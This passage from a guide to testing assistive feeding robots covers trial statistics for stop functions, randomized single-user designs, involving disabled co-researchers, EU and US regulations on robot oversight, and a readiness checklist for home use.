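| Unsafe contacts | Contacts in the wrong place or above the force limit, and near misses, per 100 approaches | Counting only injuries |
| Effort | Words or clicks per task, and a workload questionnaire | Comparing an easy task with a hard one |
| Fatigue | Ratings before and after; speech recognition errors early and late in the session | Testing only in the morning |
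| Sense of control | Ratings with working corrections and with ignored ones | Asking only about the finished system |

Two designs can be compared only if the team reports both the mistakes each robot missed and the questions it asked. Suppose a user makes 200 requests in a week and the robot misinterprets 12 of them. It asks 30 questions, nine of which each expose a mistake, and the other three mistakes lead to wrong movements. The robot has missed 25% of its mistakes, which is 1.5% of all requests, and up to 21 of its questions were unnecessary. A robot that asked 200 questions might have caught all 12 mistakes.

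For long trials, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) advises teams to log network drops, failed docking, clock errors and recovery times from the start. If the robot's clock and the camera's differ by two seconds, the measured time to repair a mistake near the face may be zero. Long trials also show whether people still use the robot once the novelty has worn off.

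### Why ratings need a robot that ignores corrections

The BRIDGE study showed that people can believe a robot has followed their correction when it hasn't, so a high user rating for control is, on its own, weak evidence that corrections work. To find out how much carrying out corrections adds to that rating, the team also needs ratings of a robot that doesn't carry them out but otherwise behaves the same way.

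*WAFFLE* (2025), a study of glasses that time a robot's bites by detecting when the wearer is chewing, shows how a comparison can change the interpretation of users' ratings. When people ate in company, 13 of 15 considered the timing with the glasses appropriate, but 13 of 15 also approved of a robot that served bites at fixed intervals. When people ate alone, all 15 approved of the timing with the glasses and only eight approved of the fixed intervals. The glasses therefore helped people eating alone, but these ratings show no such benefit at a shared table.

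To test corrections, the team can have the robot follow them in some trials and ignore them in others, in random order. If users rate their control at 6.1 out of 7 when the robot follows corrections and 5.6 when it ignores them, only half a point of the rating is due to the corrections. Sensor data should also differ between the two kinds of trial. If it doesn't, the robot may not have followed the corrections when it was supposed to.

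Researchers should deliberately ignore a disabled participant's instructions only when doing so is harmless, such as when she asks for the spoon to move slightly slower while it is well away from her face. They should never ignore requests about pressure on skin she can't feel. Stops, retreats and force limits must always work. Participants should know beforehand that the robot will ignore some of their requests, and the researchers should tell them afterward which ones.

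### How many successful stops are enough

VoiceGuard stopped the arm in all 20 of its trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A stop function that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of working in all 20 trials. Researchers usually take 5% as the cutoff, so they say that 20 successes in 20 trials rule out failure rates above about 14% with 95% confidence.

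| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

As a rule of thumb, if no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 stops without a failure. If it wants to allow for one failure, it has to plan 473 trials from the start. It can't add trials after a failure until the result looks good again. If it repairs the fault, it has to restart the count from zero.

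For a user who stops the robot twice a day, a 14% failure rate would mean a failed stop about every four days, and even a 1% rate would mean one every 50 days. This is another reason to give her two separate ways to stop the robot. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts.

A tired user should not have to say "stop" 299 times. Most of these trials can take place on the bench, using recordings of her voice from different days, with the television on and at different arm speeds. The recordings have to vary because repeating one 299 times tests the electronics but hardly tests whether the system can handle changes in her voice. She then needs to make only a few live stops in each position she will use, to show that she can reach the switch and that the microphone picks up her voice.

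The same rule of thumb works for events over time. If the system runs through ten hours of television without a false stop, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per hour, or roughly one every three hours.

### Small groups, stand-ins and tests with one person

User studies in this field rarely have more than a couple of dozen participants. VoicePilot's 6 first-attempt successes out of 11 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 83%. Small groups also miss problems altogether. If a fault affects one user in ten, say because a spasm presses the stop switch, a group of six has only a 47% chance of including anyone affected, and raising that chance to 95% takes 29 people.

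Nanavati and colleagues report in their 2024 paper on working with users that nearly half of the user studies on physically assistive robots include nobody with the disability in question. They blame slow recruitment, small numbers of potential participants and difficult travel. For a one-hour session, a disabled participant may have to book a caregiver and a vehicle and rearrange meals and medicine, and researchers seldom pay for this.

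People without disabilities can find many faults, as VoicePilot's lab members did. But they can't show how well the robot works with a weak voice, and they can lean away from a spoon when some intended users can't. The students who operated robots in the Hasegawa study weren't serving anyone who was waiting for a drink. Recruiting the intended users isn't enough if they don't use the robot themselves. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, the participants with paralysis only watched videos of a robot.

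Researchers can reach more disabled participants at events or remotely. In one project that Nanavati and colleagues describe, the team rented a booth at a rehabilitation trade fair and ran sessions with 24 people in four days. In another, people operated the robot from their homes over the internet. Both approaches are good for finding out how much needs differ, but they don't replace weeks of work with one person.

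Tests with a single person can be rigorous if the team randomizes them. Suppose a user wants to know whether the robot's clarifying questions save her time. She eats 12 meals with the robot, and the software randomly picks six in which the robot asks questions. There are 924 ways to pick six meals out of 12, so if the questions made no difference, the chance that those six meals would be the quickest is 1 in 924. With only four meals, there are six ways to pick two, so luck alone would produce even a perfect result 1 time in 6.

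This design suits differences that show up within a meal and disappear when the feature is turned off. It works badly for a robot that keeps learning, because what it learns on Monday carries over to Tuesday. The result applies only to her, but that is all she needs to choose the settings for her own robot. A manufacturer would have to repeat the test with other users.

Who chooses the tasks also affects the result. In Samuel Kunz's home, Scheidemann and colleagues set some tasks themselves so they could compare their robot with other robots, and let Kunz choose other tasks that he would most enjoy help with. They also asked whether he would rather have a robot or a human do them. This question is worth asking in other studies, since a robot can succeed at a task its user would prefer to leave to a caregiver.

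### Disabled people as co-researchers

Some teams involve disabled people long before they have anything to test. Tyler Schrenk, who was paralyzed by a spinal cord injury, joined the feeding project of Nanavati and colleagues as a community researcher in 2021. He and the team listed 15 things that can go wrong during a meal, from a cough to a conversation that interrupts a bite. He pointed out that users could deal with many of these problems if they had enough control, and the team based the design on that idea. Schrenk died in 2023, months before the first planned trial in his home, and his friend Jonathan Ko took over his role.

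The FEAST team has met regularly with its two community researchers, Aimee Whitneck and Benjamin Howe, since 2022. Their comments led the team to have the robot hold the fork at a right angle to the gripper, so that the arm blocks less of the diner's view. Whitneck, Howe, Schrenk and Ko co-authored the papers on the robots they helped develop.

Community researchers' own ratings of a robot they helped develop are less reliable as evidence. Somebody who has spent years on a robot knows its quirks and wants it to succeed, and Jenamani and colleagues warn that their two testers may have found it less tiring than a newcomer would. Community researchers should therefore shape the robot and the test plan, while other disabled people supply the ratings. Community researchers should also have a say in when to stop a trial, because they know better than the engineers how a bad week with the robot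 would affect somebody's care.

Participants should also benefit from a study. Nanavati and colleagues explained to one curious diner how the robot picks up food, and they helped a community researcher find resources to appeal a denied insurance claim. People who depend on a robot for several weeks also need to know what will replace it when the researchers take it away.

### What standards and laws require

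The rules that apply to a robot depend on the use for which the manufacturer sells it. The same arm can be sold as a household machine or as a medical device. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Robots it covers | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, an international safety standard | Personal care robots, but not medical devices | Identify hazards, reduce them by design, add protective functions, warn about what remains | Voluntary; the 2014 edition is current and a second is in the approval phase |
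| EU Machinery Regulation | Most powered machines sold in the EU | Risk assessment, safe controls and stops, instructions, CE marking | Due to replace the older Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | From August 2, 2028 for AI in products; machinery gets its own version |
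| US medical device rules | Products with a medical purpose | Depend on the device's risk class | In force |

Jenamani and colleagues classify FEAST as a "physical assistant robot" under ISO 13482 and match its safeguards to the standard, including a fork that breaks at a weak point and a filter that ignores faces outside the expected area. This is their own assessment rather than a certification. If a company sold the robot as a medical device, it would formally fall outside ISO 13482, but the standard's list of hazards would still be useful.

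Article 14 of the AI Act is the most relevant law on human oversight of such robots. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it in a safe state. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery, including robots, from the Act's direct requirements, which EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes as a sector-specific approach. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. A household robot sold in Europe today is therefore not subject to a binding human oversight rule under the AI Act.

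Medical devices stay under the Act, with the same starting date. EU law counts products that compensate for a disability as medical devices, so this could include many assistive arms. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where the rules for a product already give equivalent protection. AI in a product is high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if an outside body has to assess the product before sale. Many low-risk medical devices don't need that assessment. In July, the European Union narrowed the term "safety component" so that software used only for convenience doesn't count as performing a safety function. But a part still counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people, and a language model that determines where a hot cup goes may well qualify.

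The high-risk rules apply to medical devices on sale before August 2028 only after a significant change to their design. A company that retrains its robot's model every month will have to work out whether an update counts as a significant change.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Obi is in Class I, the lowest, according to Padmanabha and colleagues. Most Class I devices can go on sale without an FDA review, but their makers generally have to register them, label them correctly and report serious injuries. The FDA's revised quality rules have applied since February 2, 2026, though some Class I devices are exempt from most of them. Obi is sold with two buttons, and a company that added a language model couldn't assume that the arm remained exempt from review, because the exemption doesn't cover devices that work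 in a fundamentally different way.

These laws specify what a manufacturer must consider, but a team still has to decide how many undetected misinterpretations are acceptable when a robot works near someone's face. It should write down that limit before testing begins. University studies also need approval from an ethics board, which both feeding projects obtained.

### A checklist before the robot stays in the home

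The user, her caregiver and the team should go through these questions together, and the team should show its evidence for each answer. If any of the first four answers is no, the robot isn't ready to stay. The numbers are starting points for a robot that works near the face.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Can she stop the arm in two separate ways? | 299 bench trials of each without a failure; live stops in bed, in her chair and with her mouth full |
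| Does the arm stay safe if the power, network or laptop fails? | The team has cut each one during every part of the task, using a dummy |
| Do the speed and force limits hold whatever anyone says? | Ten requests in a row for "faster" or "harder" leave the arm within its limits |
| Does the robot catch dangerous misinterpretations? | At least 200 of her own requests, some made late in the evening, with no missed mistake that led to unsafe contact |
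| Do her corrections change the movement? | Sensor readings before and after; ratings compared with ignored corrections |
| Can she and her caregiver manage without the team? | A week of normal use with the researchers out of the house and on call |
| Does somebody answer when the robot gets stuck? | Named people, waiting times measured at mealtimes, and a plan for when nobody answers |
| Has she decided who may watch and what they may keep? | Written consent, and a way to end a session that she has tried herself |
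| Can she reverse something the robot has learned? | She or her caregiver has deleted a preference and restored an earlier version |
| Does the robot meet the rules where she lives? | The manufacturer's written statement of which rules apply; ethics approval if this is a study |
| Is it clear when the trial must stop? | Written limits, such as one failed stop or one contact above the force limit |
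| Can she manage if the robot breaks or leaves? | A care plan for that day, agreed with the people who would have to carry it out |
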